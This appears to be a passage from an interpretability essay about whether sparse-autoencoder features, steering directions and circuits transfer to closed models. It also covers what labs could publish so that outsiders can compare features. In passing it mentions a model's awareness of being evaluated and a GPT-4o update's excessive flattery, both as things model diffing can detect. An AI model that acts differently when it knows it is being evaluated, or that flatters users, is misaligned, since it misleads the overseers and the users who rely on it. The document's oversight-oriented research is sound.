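Expectations about which concepts a model represents carry over most easily to undisclosed models, and a model's behaviour can help confirm them. A model that translates Arabic well must represent Arabic in some form, though not necessarily as a single feature.

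A dictionary trained on one model can't be applied directly to a closed model. Its encoder was trained on the first model's activations, and the closed model's activations may have a different width and will almost certainly have different axes. Even with a map between the two activation spaces, the results from Gemma suggest that the dictionary would need a lot more training.

A steering direction has the same problem with axes, and using one also requires being able to change the model's activations as it runs. Its effect may also differ between models, as it did for the "evil" direction that Jiralerspong and Bricken moved from Llama to Qwen.

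Circuits are the least likely to carry over in detail, since transformers and Mamba use different components even for induction, and we can't be sure which components exist in a closed model with an unknown design. Known circuits can still help us decide what to look for, because any model that performs induction must somehow connect a token with what followed it earlier in the text.

### Why outsiders can't run the comparison

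Model stitching and crosscoders both train on pairs of activations from the two models being compared. Matching separate dictionaries doesn't need such pairs for training, but it still requires an SAE trained on each model's activations. None of these methods work with access only to a model's text output.

Outsiders can compare what the models write, but similar answers can come from different internal features. They can also study an open model as a stand-in, which may be reasonable for common concepts, but nobody outside the company can measure how well it matches the undisclosed model on the concepts that matter most.

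The companies that develop these models have the access needed to study their features, and some have published results, such as OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 and Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic also used model diffing, which compares models' internal representations, for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. This method helped track how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training.

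This work shows that SAEs and crosscoders can find features in closed models. It provides little evidence on whether those features match the ones in another company's models, since each study covered one model or versions of the same model. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have flagged the excessive flattery in a GPT-4o update before OpenAI released it. Only OpenAI, or someone it gave access to, could have run that check.

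### What a laboratory could publish without revealing its design

Matching features by when they fire doesn't require anyone to share activations or decoder vectors. A laboratory could train an SAE on its closed model, run it on a public collection of text, and publish the words on which each feature fired. Outsiders could then run an open model on the same text and look for features that fire on the most similar sets of words. Reporting words instead of tokens would avoid revealing how the tokenizer splits the text.

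The list should probably show only whether each feature was on or off. When a feature in a ReLU SAE is on, its strength is a linear function of the activation, so someone with exact strengths for many features and tokens might be able to estimate the width of the layer. On/off records contain less information but are enough to compute Jaccard similarity and its chance level.

The laboratory would also need to publish a baseline. For instance, it could train a second SAE on the same model with a different random seed and release the same kind of list. Training a second frontier model with a different seed would give a better baseline but would cost far more.

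A more cautious laboratory could run the comparison itself and publish only the scores. Outsiders could choose the open model, the text and several hundred features in advance, including rare and abstract ones, so that the laboratory couldn't pick the most favorable examples. Readers would have to trust the reported scores unless an independent auditor had access to the model.

Firing records still wouldn't show whether matched features affect the models' outputs in the same way. To test that, the laboratory could turn off each matched feature and report how the probabilities of a fixed list of next words changed, and outsiders could do the same with the open model. The laboratory wouldn't have to say which layer it had changed or whether that layer used attention.
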